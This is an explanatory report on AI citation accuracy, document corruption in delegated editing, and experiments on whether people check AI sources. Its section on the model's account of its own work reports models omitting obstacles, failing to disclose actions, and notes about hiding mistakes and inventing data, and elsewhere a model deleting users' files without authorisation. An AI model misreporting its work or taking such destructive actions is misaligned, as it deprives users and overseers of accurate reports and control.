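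The choice of tools drew the most criticism. Legal IT Insider complained in *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer reported in *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results published. We don't know why, but if companies tend to withdraw after a bad result, the published scores will make legal AI look better than it is.

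There is little evidence from 2026 on the leading legal products. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations didn't fall consistently. GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. A new model therefore doesn't necessarily cite better than the last, although we can't infer from this test how GPT-5.1 would do inside a legal database.

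Software can also check citations, with mixed results so far. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a test on legal briefs with planted errors. The system that caught the most errors found 83% of them, but it also flagged more correct citations than wrong ones. At that rate, in a brief with 100 citations, twelve of them wrong, it would flag about ten of the wrong ones and more than ten correct ones. A lawyer who checked only the flagged citations could save time but would miss about two errors.

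### Citations outside legal databases

Most people who ask an AI system a question get links to web pages rather than to an edited legal database. Two large audits in 2026 measured how well these linked pages support the answers.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the cited pages exist. They followed the links in answers from ten systems to 100 research questions. If a link didn't work, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had no copy, they concluded the page had probably never existed. The table shows six of the ten systems. Deep research systems run many searches and write a long report.

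| System | Links that don't work | Links that probably never existed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Gemini's deep research system gave about 113 links per question, so a typical report would contain around fifteen invented links. Some of these pages may have existed without the archive saving them, so the last column could be a little too high. On a second set of questions with newer models, 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links didn't work, compared with 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

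This problem is fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave the three newer models a small program that tests links and let them correct their answers before finishing. The share of links confirmed as broken fell below 1% for all three. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visits, but most of those appeared to work in a real browser.

A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence citing it. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 761,495 citations in answers to questions from 28 expert forums. The answers came from ten models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. For 30.6% of the citations, the page didn't support the sentence. Usually the claim was missing from the page, and slight distortions were less common.

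Another language model, GPT-4o mini, made these judgments, and it agreed well with people on samples of 200 citations. The exact rate is uncertain because the researchers could retrieve only 58% of the distinct pages, but it is close to an earlier result. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues found about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search unsupported by their sources.

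Seo and colleagues also checked whether each source was a suitable type for the question. Experts rated types of source for each field, so a personal blog might be acceptable for a cooking question but not a medical one. By this measure, 27.1% of citations came from an unsuitable type of source. Pages whose purpose conflicted with the question, such as an advertisement cited for a factual answer, accounted for 5.1% of citations. The published breakdown implies that about 53% of citations failed at least one of the three tests.

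The models that did well on one test often did badly on another. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's sources were unsuitable, but 42.3% of its citations didn't support the sentence they were attached to. Claude Haiku had the lowest rate of unsupported citations, at 12.3%, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. Models from the same company tended to have similar results, which suggests that the search system matters a lot. Newer models have since been released, so current rates may differ.

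About a fifth of all citations passed the other two tests but came from an unsuitable type of source. For example, an answer about a drug dose might accurately report what a personal blog says. A reviewer who compares the answer with the blog will find that they match, and must judge separately whether a blog is a suitable source. For most of the models, unsuitable sources were nearly twice as common in fields such as medicine, law and finance as in others.

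## Delegated document editing: errors outside the passage the reviewer is looking at

A reviewer checking an AI assistant's answer knows that any false statement must be somewhere in that answer. When the assistant edits a document, an error can be outside the passage it was asked to change. If a manager asks it to shorten clause 12 and it also changes the price in clause 30, the manager has no reason to reread clause 30, and no citation points to the change.

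This can happen because software often edits a document by having the model write out the whole document again with the change included. Any sentence can then come out different, including those nobody asked to change. In a targeted edit, the model instead specifies the text to find and its replacement, which leaves the rest of the file alone unless the search matches the wrong text.

### The round-trip test

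*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper, is the largest test of this problem. It evaluates 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 professional fields from accounting to music notation. The benchmark has 310 sets of files, each built around a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, or roughly three to eight pages.

The researchers paired each editing instruction with a second one that undoes it, so a model that follows both perfectly should end up with the original document. This avoids the usual need for an expert to write out the correct result of every edit before anyone can score a model's version.

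One of the documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The first instruction tells the model to split the ledger into separate files by expense category, and the second to merge them into one file in date order. A made-up ledger with four entries is enough to show how this works:

| Date | Category | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Hosting | $240 |
| 5 March | Travel | $1,180 |
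| 9 March | Food | $86 |
| 12 March | Travel | $415 |

The model should produce three files, with two entries in the travel file. A new session, with no memory of the first, then merges them. If the model typed $1,810 instead of $1,180 while splitting the ledger, the merged version will normally contain $1,810. Comparing it with the original exposes the error but doesn't show whether it came from the split or the merge.

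Some mistakes also cancel out. If the model puts the food entry in the travel file without changing its wording, merging by date returns the entry to its original place, and the model gets full marks despite the bad split. The test therefore measures only whether the content survives editing, not how well the model did the job overall.

Each model made ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits, starting each round trip from the document the previous one produced. The score is sim(*s*, *ŝ*), the similarity between the original document *s* and the final one *ŝ*, where 1 means the two are equivalent. The researchers wrote a separate similarity function for each field. For recipes, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't.

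### How much the models damaged

The three best models lost an average of 25% by the end, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. In the table, a large failure is a single round trip in which a model lost at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after one round trip | Score after ten | Runs with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
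| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |

The similarity functions give more weight to some parts of a document than others, so a loss of 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. Results also differed greatly between fields, which the averages don't show. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models preserved the files almost perfectly. But even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' threshold of 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields, and models generally did worse on ordinary prose than on code.

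A few large failures accounted for at least 80% of the total loss for every model, while many other round trips were nearly perfect. About 86% of GPT 5.4's runs got through the first round trip without a large failure, but only 45% got through all ten. Many reviewers who decide how much to trust a tool by checking its first few edits would therefore see no serious error until after they had stopped looking for one.

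Better models also made errors that are harder to see. Missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss in the two weakest models, but 22% to 27% in the two Claude models, where the rest came from content that was still there but wrong. A person is much less likely to notice one changed amount in an eight-page document than to notice that the document has shrunk to six pages.

When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools to read files, write files and run code, the models' final scores were about 6 points lower on average than without the tools. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. One reason may be that the models often wrote out whole files instead of making targeted edits, which could have protected the rest of the file. GPT 5.4 relied on code alone for 45% of its edits, and GPT 4.1 for 10%.

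In a separate test with GPT 5.4 in five fields, the final score dropped from 91.4% for documents of about 1,000 tokens to 59.9% for documents of about 10,000 tokens. The longer documents would still be only about 15 pages, much shorter than the forty-page supply contract in the earlier example.

Irrelevant files also did some harm. The main test included 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the model didn't need. Without them, GPT 5.4's final score rose from 71.5% to 77.8%, though the difference after one round trip was only 0.4 points. It therefore seems sensible to give the assistant only the files it needs for an edit, although limiting files in the same way for a question could leave the customer's cancellation out of the answer.

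### What the results leave open

The paper's title attracted a lot of attention, and the researchers later published a clarification. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test. It puts the loss at 19% to 34% for strong models, which matches the five best in the paper, and below 1% in Python. The researchers didn't measure task completion or user satisfaction, and they don't argue against using AI at work.

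They also point out that their tools were basic, and that commercial products can reduce the damage with verification steps and software built for a particular field. That is plausible, but the clarification doesn't include any measurement of how much these products help, which is what a company choosing an editing tool would most want to know.

The DELEGATE-52 scores also don't show how often a small request, such as the manager's edit to clause 12, damages text elsewhere, because most of the tasks reorganise or convert a large part of the document. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, tasks that involved splitting and merging scored slightly worse than average, and tasks that involved changing short strings of text scored slightly better. Shortening one clause is probably a good deal safer than reorganising a ledger.

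The models tested are also no longer the latest. GPT 5.4 dates from March 2026, and models had improved quickly before then. GPT 4o, from November 2024, scored only 14.7%. Current models would probably score higher than 71.5%, perhaps much higher.

Instruction-following tests provide some evidence for this. TechRadar's *I tested ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 to see if it could handle a change* reports OpenAI's own figures, in which GPT-6.2 followed the instructions in 78.1% of especially hard prompts, up from 62.5% for GPT-6. The reviewer also asked the model for a week of dinners, then said that Wednesday's had to be portable and eaten cold. The model adapted that meal and left the others alone. This is the right behaviour, but changing one meal in a plan is a much simpler task than making twenty edits to a ledger.

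### Comparing versions

Reading the final text is a poor way to find an unwanted change. A contract with the wrong price in clause 30 reads just as well as one with the right price, so the reviewer would have to remember the old figure to notice. Comparing the document with an earlier version avoids this, because an ordinary program can mark every difference between the two texts without needing to understand the contract.

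Checking a comparison of the two versions can also be much quicker than rereading the document. A forty-page contract might contain 16,000 words, which take over an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If the comparison shows 15 changes and each takes half a minute to judge, the reviewer finishes in under eight minutes. The advantage disappears if the model has reworded half the contract, because a changed price is then one of hundreds of marked changes. This is a good reason to ask for narrow edits and to reject an edit that changes far more than the request required.

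Tracked changes in Word serve the same purpose for a local edit if the reviewer looks at every mark. They are not enough in two common situations.

The first kind of error is when the model should have changed something and didn't. If the manager asks for "sixty days" to become "ninety days" throughout and the model changes five places out of six, the tracked changes show the five correct edits but not the place it missed. The manager could find that place by searching for "sixty".

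The other case is when content moves. After the ledger is split into three files, an ordinary comparison may mark almost every line as deleted from one place and added in another, so it is better to compare entries regardless of their order. The original four entries add up to $1,921, and the three files with the mistyped travel expense add up to $2,551. Comparing totals is therefore enough to catch this error, but it wouldn't catch a wrong date or an entry in the wrong category. A company could catch the wrong date by having a simple script, rather than the model, merge the files and compare the result with the original, but someone would still have to check the categories.

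In a long series of edits, it also matters which earlier version the reviewer compares each draft with. If they use only the one immediately before, an error they miss in the third edit will not show up as a change in later comparisons. Comparing the final draft with the last version a person fully approved gives them another chance to catch it.

That version must be stored where the model can't alter it, because tracked changes are lost if the file containing them is deleted. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files while working in Codex, its coding agent, mostly when users had given it full access to their computers without any isolation. Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare* explains that the model was trying to set up a temporary folder and sometimes deleted the user's main folder by mistake.

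A second model is a weak substitute for a comparison program. Laban and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to rate how closely edited documents matched the originals. When the two were similar in length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the researchers' own scores. Models used as judges tended to be too generous, because a document with a serious error can still look much like the original. A model might do better if it were given a list of the differences and only had to explain them, but the researchers didn't test this.

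### The model's account of its own work

After an edit, assistants usually write a short summary of what they did, and a busy reviewer may read only that. The summary may miss a change, as Copilot's summaries in Word can. It may also leave out a problem that stopped the model from doing the work.

OpenAI found a problem of this kind in two models it released in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes Astra for complex professional work and says its documents and spreadsheets follow a user's templates more closely. But Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex* reports that in two of OpenAI's tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle they had run into, such as that the file they were supposed to edit was missing. Instructions OpenAI put into Codex reduced the problem, according to Clubic.

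Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to a passage from OpenAI's safety report that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. One exception was reporting obstacles, which they did less well. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests that model hadn't accurately disclosed its actions. While developing the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found notes in which the model told itself to hide mistakes from users and make up missing data, according to Business Today's *From rogue uploads to hallucinated data*.

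Suppose Priya, the sales manager, asks an assistant to put the final third-quarter figures into a report, a slide deck and a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet isn't in the folder. The assistant updates the other two files and reports that the figures are now final. Priya compares both files with their earlier versions and finds every change correct, but a colleague still has a spreadsheet with the preliminary figure of 12%.

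The added instructions make such an omission less likely in Codex, but other products that use the same model may not have them. Priya can ask the assistant to list each file she named and say whether it changed it. This should help, though the list comes from the same model. She can also check the folder's record of which files changed and when, which doesn't come from the model. If she asked for changes to three files and the record shows only two, she knows that something is missing before she reads the summary.

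## Experiments on whether readers check an AI's sources

A citation helps readers find an error only if they open it, and it could reassure them enough that they don't. Suppose Priya reads that northern sales rose 12%, with a link to the final report, which gives 9%. If she opens the link, she can correct the figure. But she may take the link itself as evidence that the figure is right and read on, even though she would have looked up a number with no source.

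Both effects could occur in the same office, so studies need to measure which is larger. Observing people at work can't settle this, because those who open links may differ in other ways from those who don't. In a good experiment, researchers randomly choose who sees citations, let those people open the sources, and include answers they know to be wrong.

### Citations and trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations reassure readers. Each of the 303 online participants asked a chatbot ten of their own questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five.

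Some participants who were shown citations got links from a Google search on the answer. Others got links left over from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the Moon might cite a page on party etiquette. Both kinds of citation appeared as numbers in square brackets, and participants saw the web address only when they moved the mouse over a number.

Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without, and one citation raised trust as much as five. They trusted random citations less than relevant ones. According to the abstract, even random citations raised trust compared with no citations. The main text includes that comparison only for random citations that participants had checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

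Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, and 58% of those who saw citations never did so. Those who never did had no way to tell a random citation from a relevant one, so a worthless source would have given them any reassurance that a relevant one did.

The additional trust may have been justified. Ding and colleagues don't report how many of the chatbot's answers were right, and if nearly all were, the participants who trusted them more were better off.

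A larger experiment did include wrong answers, but its participants couldn't open the sources. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots included source icons, some expressed the chatbot's confidence, and some did neither. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose that was five times too high.

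Participants could not click the icons, so the icons' only possible effect was to reassure them, and that effect was very small. The type of indicator explained about 0.2% of the variation in how accurate participants thought the answer was, and no difference between any two types was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones (3.63 versus 3.78 out of 5).

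Participants trusted the medical answers less than the others, both before and after the researchers told them which answers were right. Once they knew, the indicators no longer made a detectable difference to trust, which is unsurprising because people who already know an answer is wrong don't need an indicator to judge it.

The experiment used a single screenshot and participants had nothing at stake, so it may well understate how much citations reassure people in practice. Still, it gives little support for the idea that source icons alone make readers less careful.

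### Citations and wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of both effects together. The researchers gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta and then gave their own. The researchers let them open Theta's sources but asked them not to search the web themselves.

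Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half came with three links, and half came with a paragraph of explanation. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations of correctness, links and explanation once, and the researchers randomly matched combinations to questions. The links led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate.

| What came with Theta's answer | Participants who accepted it when it was wrong | Participants who accepted it when it was right |
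|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% |

Sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points when the answer came without an explanation and by about 6 points when it came with one. The smaller effect is probably more relevant to business software, because assistants rarely give an answer without explaining it.

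Explanations made participants more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong, so they reduced overcorrection but also lowered the detection rate. Sources reduced overcorrection and raised the detection rate, which means they helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources also raised participants' average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Fewer of those answers were wrong than without sources, but 68% still were.

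The detection rates are very low. With sources alone, participants rejected 31.8% of wrong answers (*d*) and 26.6% of right ones (*o*). By the break-even formula *o*/(*d* + *o*), these reviewers would improve on Theta's answers only if Theta were wrong more than 46% of the time. Without sources or explanations, the threshold would be 60%.

These thresholds are unsuitable for offices because Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, and the wrong answers often sounded more plausible than the right ones. A sales manager checking her own region's figures should do much better. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over to office work than its size.

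Participants could have spotted some of Theta's mistakes without opening a source. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted the answers they accompanied. One answered yes to the Brazil question and then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Participants still accepted the self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions came with particular questions and weren't randomised, so the questions may explain part of the gap.

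### Who checks, and when

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants opened a source for about 26% of the answers that had sources, but the rate varied widely between people. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one for every answer that had sources. If every participant had the same 26% chance of checking each of the four answers, about 93 would never have opened a source and only one or two would have done so every time.

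Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found an even sharper split. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with access to a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. Participants could use a web search button beneath the chatbot or any other site or AI tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Counting only ordinary websites, not chatbots or AI-written search summaries, 82 people checked all six questions and 63 checked none.

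People who checked ran their own searches and hardly ever used the chatbot's links, which made up only 1% of the ordinary pages they visited. Searching separately can help, because Priya might find the final sales report by searching the finance folder when the chatbot's citation leads only to the preliminary one. Counting clicks on citations can therefore badly underestimate how much people check.

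Yazan and colleagues conclude that existing attitudes drive the decision to check, because people who trusted chatbots visited fewer outside sites. This may be right, but they measured trust after the task, so low trust could be a result of checking as well as a cause. A participant who looked up six answers and found three mistakes would probably report less trust in chatbots than one who looked up nothing.

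The researchers did randomise which answers were wrong, and this result is clearer. Participants were no more likely to visit an outside website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Kim and colleagues found much the same, with participants opening sources for 27.9% of wrong answers and 28.2% of right ones when the answers came without an explanation.

Relying on reviewers to notice what needs checking is a serious problem if they can't tell which claims are doubtful. Suppose Priya's report has fifty linked claims, one of them wrong, and she opens a quarter of the links. Without knowing which claim to doubt, she has only a one in four chance of opening the link for the wrong one.

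Yazan and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to a neutral chatbot or a warm one, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" The warm style roughly doubled the odds that a participant agreed with a wrong answer. The evidence is fairly weak, because the result only just reached statistical significance and the warm chatbot didn't detectably reduce accuracy. But there is no harm in asking a supplier for the plainer style.

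People may also overestimate how carefully they check. In a separate survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that 94.7% reported verifying answers some of the time, 3.9% never and 1.4% always. "Some of the time" could mean anything from every day to once last month, so the survey doesn't contradict the experiments and isn't reliable evidence that staff are checking.

### Whether opening a source helps

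Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment who opened a source got 60.1% of answers right, compared with 49.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. When Theta was wrong, the figures were 37.0% and 24.2%. Opening a source may not account for this 13-point gap, because participants decided for themselves whether to open one, and the two groups may have differed from the start.

In particular, people who open a source may already doubt the answer. A doubtful reader is more likely both to click and to reject the answer, even if the page is useless. The same problem affects Ding and colleagues' finding that participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. They may have lost trust because of what they found, or checked because they already had little trust. The theory behind the study, which treats checking as a sign of distrust, predicts the second.

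In Kim and colleagues' study, people who opened sources also did better when Theta was right, with 81.7% correct against 74.8% for those who didn't. General doubt therefore can't fully explain the result, because a greater tendency to reject answers would, by itself, have made them do worse in those cases. But they may have been more careful or better informed than the others, which would have helped them with both right and wrong answers whether or not they clicked.

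The randomised part of the experiment can be used to test the size of the effect. When Theta was wrong, participants got about 27% of answers right with sources and 19.5% without, a gain of 8 points. Participants who had sources opened one for only a quarter of Theta's wrong answers. If sources helped only when participants opened them, opening one would have to raise accuracy by about 32 points, much more than the 13 points in the simple comparison.

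That is hard to believe, because it would mean that the people who opened sources would have got only about 5% of these answers right without them. Some of the 8-point gain may be chance, or the sources may have influenced people who didn't open them. So the experiment is good evidence that providing sources helped, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how much opening one helps.

Other evidence also suggests that the pages themselves made a difference. When answers came without an explanation, adding sources made participants spend 11 seconds longer on right answers and 30 seconds longer on wrong ones. The researchers had randomised both the sources and the errors, so differences between people who click on sources and people who don't can't explain this. The most likely reason is that some participants found a page that contradicted Theta and stopped to work out which to believe.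 Forty-five participants wrote afterwards that they had gone against Theta when the sources disagreed with it.

Participants who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. The links led to whole web pages, and citations that show the relevant evidence in place might work better. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested citations that expand to show excerpts, and then the sources behind those excerpts. In its lab study, participants who used these citations improved AI-written claims substantially more than people who used a tool for chatting with research papers, with about the same effort.

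Searching the web more widely doesn't always help either. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the number of ordinary websites a participant visited was almost unrelated to accuracy, partly because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. One question asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but Wikipedia ranked Venezuela higher, so a participant who checked the chatbot's wrong answer on Wikipedia would have found support for it.

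People who used other AI tools more were more accurate overall, and Yazan and colleagues suggest using these tools to verify answers. But in their analysis, a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they used other tools more than usual. If the second tool were improving accuracy, one would expect to see the improvement on those questions, unless people saved it for the ones they found hardest. People who consult several AI tools may just be better at this kind of task.

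### Reasoning puzzles

People might check more if checking were easier. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants could often test an answer in their heads. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition or reasoning.

The 1,372 participants worked through 9,593 problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the original test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

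Some participants had no chatbot. The others could consult one, and did so on more than half of the problems. Hidden instructions randomly made the chatbot right on some problems and wrong on others. In the first experiment, compared with participants who had no chatbot, those who had one were 25 points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

The pattern also appeared in the second experiment, which put participants under time pressure, and in the third, which paid them for correct answers and gave them feedback after each problem. Money and feedback improved performance, but the chatbot still made people less accurate when it was wrong. People who trusted AI more, and people who enjoyed effortful thinking less, were more likely to follow its wrong answers. These differences are correlational, since researchers can't randomly assign how much people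 trust AI or enjoy effortful thinking.

Following the chatbot was reasonable on average. If a right answer raises accuracy by 25 points and a wrong one lowers it by 15, the chatbot improves overall accuracy as long as it is wrong on fewer than 62.5% of problems. With an error rate of 10%, the average gain would be 21 points. This helps explain why people in Shaw and Nave's study still followed bad answers when they were paid to be careful. Someone with a mostly reliable assistant does well by trusting it, but the remaining errors then end up in the work uncorrected.

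Office documents can be harder to check than these puzzles. You can test whether the ball costs 5 cents by adding 5 cents to $1.05, but Priya has to find and open the report to learn whether northern sales rose 12% or 9%. The puzzle-solvers accepted wrong answers that they could have tested in seconds. Checking Priya's figure takes more effort, so the puzzles may understate how often office workers accept wrong answers.

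In other respects, the experiments may overstate the problem. Their puzzles are designed to mislead, unlike most sales figures. Priya also knows her region, so she might find a 12% rise odd in a bad quarter, and she will have to answer for the figure if it's wrong. The 15-point loss therefore can't be applied to business documents, and the experiments weren't designed to test whether citations would reduce it.

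### Click rates outside the laboratory

People seem to check even less when they aren't in an experiment. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed the browsing of a panel of Google users. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google places on the results page. Users clicked a source cited in the summary on just 1% of visits to those pages.

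How often readers check sources depends heavily on the setting and on how checking is defined. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of several chatbots, ChatGPT had the highest click rate, at about 12%. Most satisfaction scores were high despite the limited checking, even for Qwen, whose references were less accurate.

| Study | What counted as checking | How often people did it |
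|---|---|---|
| *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* | Clicking a source in an AI Overview | 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers |
| *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* | Clicking a reference in ChatGPT | about 12% |
| Kim and colleagues | Opening a source | 26% of answers |
| Yazan and colleagues | Visiting any ordinary website | about 55% of questions |

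People probably open sources more often when they are being watched. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues observed 16 people over video as they used ChatGPT and talked through their reasoning. These participants opened sources 63.8% of the time, well over twice the rate in the online experiment. Yazan and colleagues' participants knew that an extension was recording their browsing, and they saw a search button on every question.

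People probably check sources more often at work than the 1% rate for Google searches suggests. Many people who search the web want a quick fact and lose nothing if it's slightly wrong, and some check in other ways, such as clicking an ordinary search result. A manager about to send figures to the board has more reason to check the source. But comparable rates for workplace assistants such as Copilot are hard to find, so it isn't clear how much more often people check there.

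Click rates alone wouldn't show whether citations help staff catch errors, because staff might click mainly on claims they already doubted. A company could learn more by randomly giving some employees drafts with citations and others the same drafts without, planting a few errors in both, and comparing how many each group corrected. It would need to keep the planted errors from reaching customers. It would probably also have to warn staff about the test, which could make them check more carefully than usual.

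## Checking extracted figures against the source table

Opening a source is only part of checking an answer against it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues showed each suggested figure on the same screen as the table it came from, so participants did not have to open the source. Failure to open it therefore cannot explain why some participants accepted wrong figures.

The task is close to a real office job. A bank that needs emissions figures from hundreds of companies might have a model extract them and pay people to check the results. The version that Beck and colleagues published in *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026 has the same 2,784 participants and main findings as the 2025 preprint.

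### Where the tables came from

The tables and their correct answers came from an earlier project. In *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting*, Beck, Steinberg and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to extract greenhouse gas emissions from 139 company reports. Two people then independently checked the figures from each report. They had no background in environmental accounting but had attended two training sessions and done practice checks.

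The two checkers agreed on everything in 83 reports. The other 56 went to four experts working in two pairs, and in half of those the pairs disagreed about at least one entry. All four experts then met to settle the remaining disagreements. Some of these figures are hard to judge, even for specialists who have the whole report.

The difficulty comes mostly from the rules for which figures count. A figure was correct only if it covered the whole company, was an absolute amount rather than a percentage, was a total rather than a part, and belonged to the right scope. Scope 1 is what a company emits directly, for example from its vehicles. Scope 2 is emissions from the electricity and heat it buys, and Scope 3 is emissions from everything else in its value chain, such as business travel.

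### One item on the screen

One screen showed emissions for a business called Jelmoli. At the top was the question: "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" Below it was the table, which included this row:

| | Unit | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 3 emissions | tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | 869 | 533 |

Under the table, the participant chose "Correct" or "Incorrect". A summary of the rules followed at the bottom of the screen.

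Finding 533 in the right row and column takes a few seconds, but the table's heading names only Jelmoli. If Jelmoli were one business in a larger group that had published the report, the figure would cover only part of the company and the answer would be "Incorrect". A participant who stopped after finding the number would not consider this possibility.

### How the experiment worked

Everyone read three screens of instructions, saw two worked examples and then judged the same ten tables. The researchers randomly varied three things:

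- For half of the participants, the first three suggestions were all wrong. For the other half, they were all right.
- Half had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. The others only had to mark it as incorrect.
- Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Four of them had a wrong figure and three had a right one.

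### Errors that people caught

The Jelmoli row can illustrate the kinds of error behind the detection rates already mentioned. The examples in the middle column are made up.

| Kind of error | What it would look like here | Participants who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered digits or an invented number | 553 | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or scope | 869, the figure for 2019 | about 77% |
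| A number that breaks a reporting rule | 533, if it covered only some of the company's sites | 31% |

Having the table in view worked fairly well for the first two kinds of error, but around one participant in five still missed errors they could have found by reading one row carefully.

The 31% is worse than chance, since a coin toss would have rejected half of the figures that broke a rule. Most participants probably found the number where they expected it and took that as proof. However, the percentage may come from a single table. Beck and colleagues mention only two tables with very low accuracy, BlackBerry's and the airline JetBlue's, and the BlackBerry figure was right. With a different table, the result for rule errors could easily have been 20% or 50%.

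BlackBerry's table led to the opposite mistake. Companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions from the average emissions of the local electricity grid (the location-based method) or from those of the suppliers they have contracts with (the market-based method). A factory that buys wind power in a region full of coal plants will have high location-based emissions and low market-based emissions. Both figures are valid, but a reader who doesn't know about the two methods may think one is an error.

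This probably explains why only 21% of participants accepted BlackBerry's figure. The summary of rules on the Jelmoli screen defined Scope 2 only as emissions from purchased electricity, which would not have helped them.

### Typing a correction

Participants who had to enter a correct value rejected fewer figures than those who only had to mark a figure as incorrect. They missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures. They judged 68% of the tables correctly, against 66% for the other group, but this difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for participants' age, attitudes and other characteristics.

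Beck and colleagues emphasise missed errors in their paper's abstract, and suggest that where these are a concern, one group should flag errors and another should correct them. They reason that people accept doubtful figures to avoid the effort of typing a correction. But having to supply a replacement may also make people look for one, and those who can't find it may realise that the original was right.

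An earlier analysis of the same experiment, in Beck's doctoral dissertation *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), fits the second explanation a little better. Among participants with no bonus and no early errors, the drop in wrong rejections was clear, but the rise in missed errors was small enough to be due to chance.

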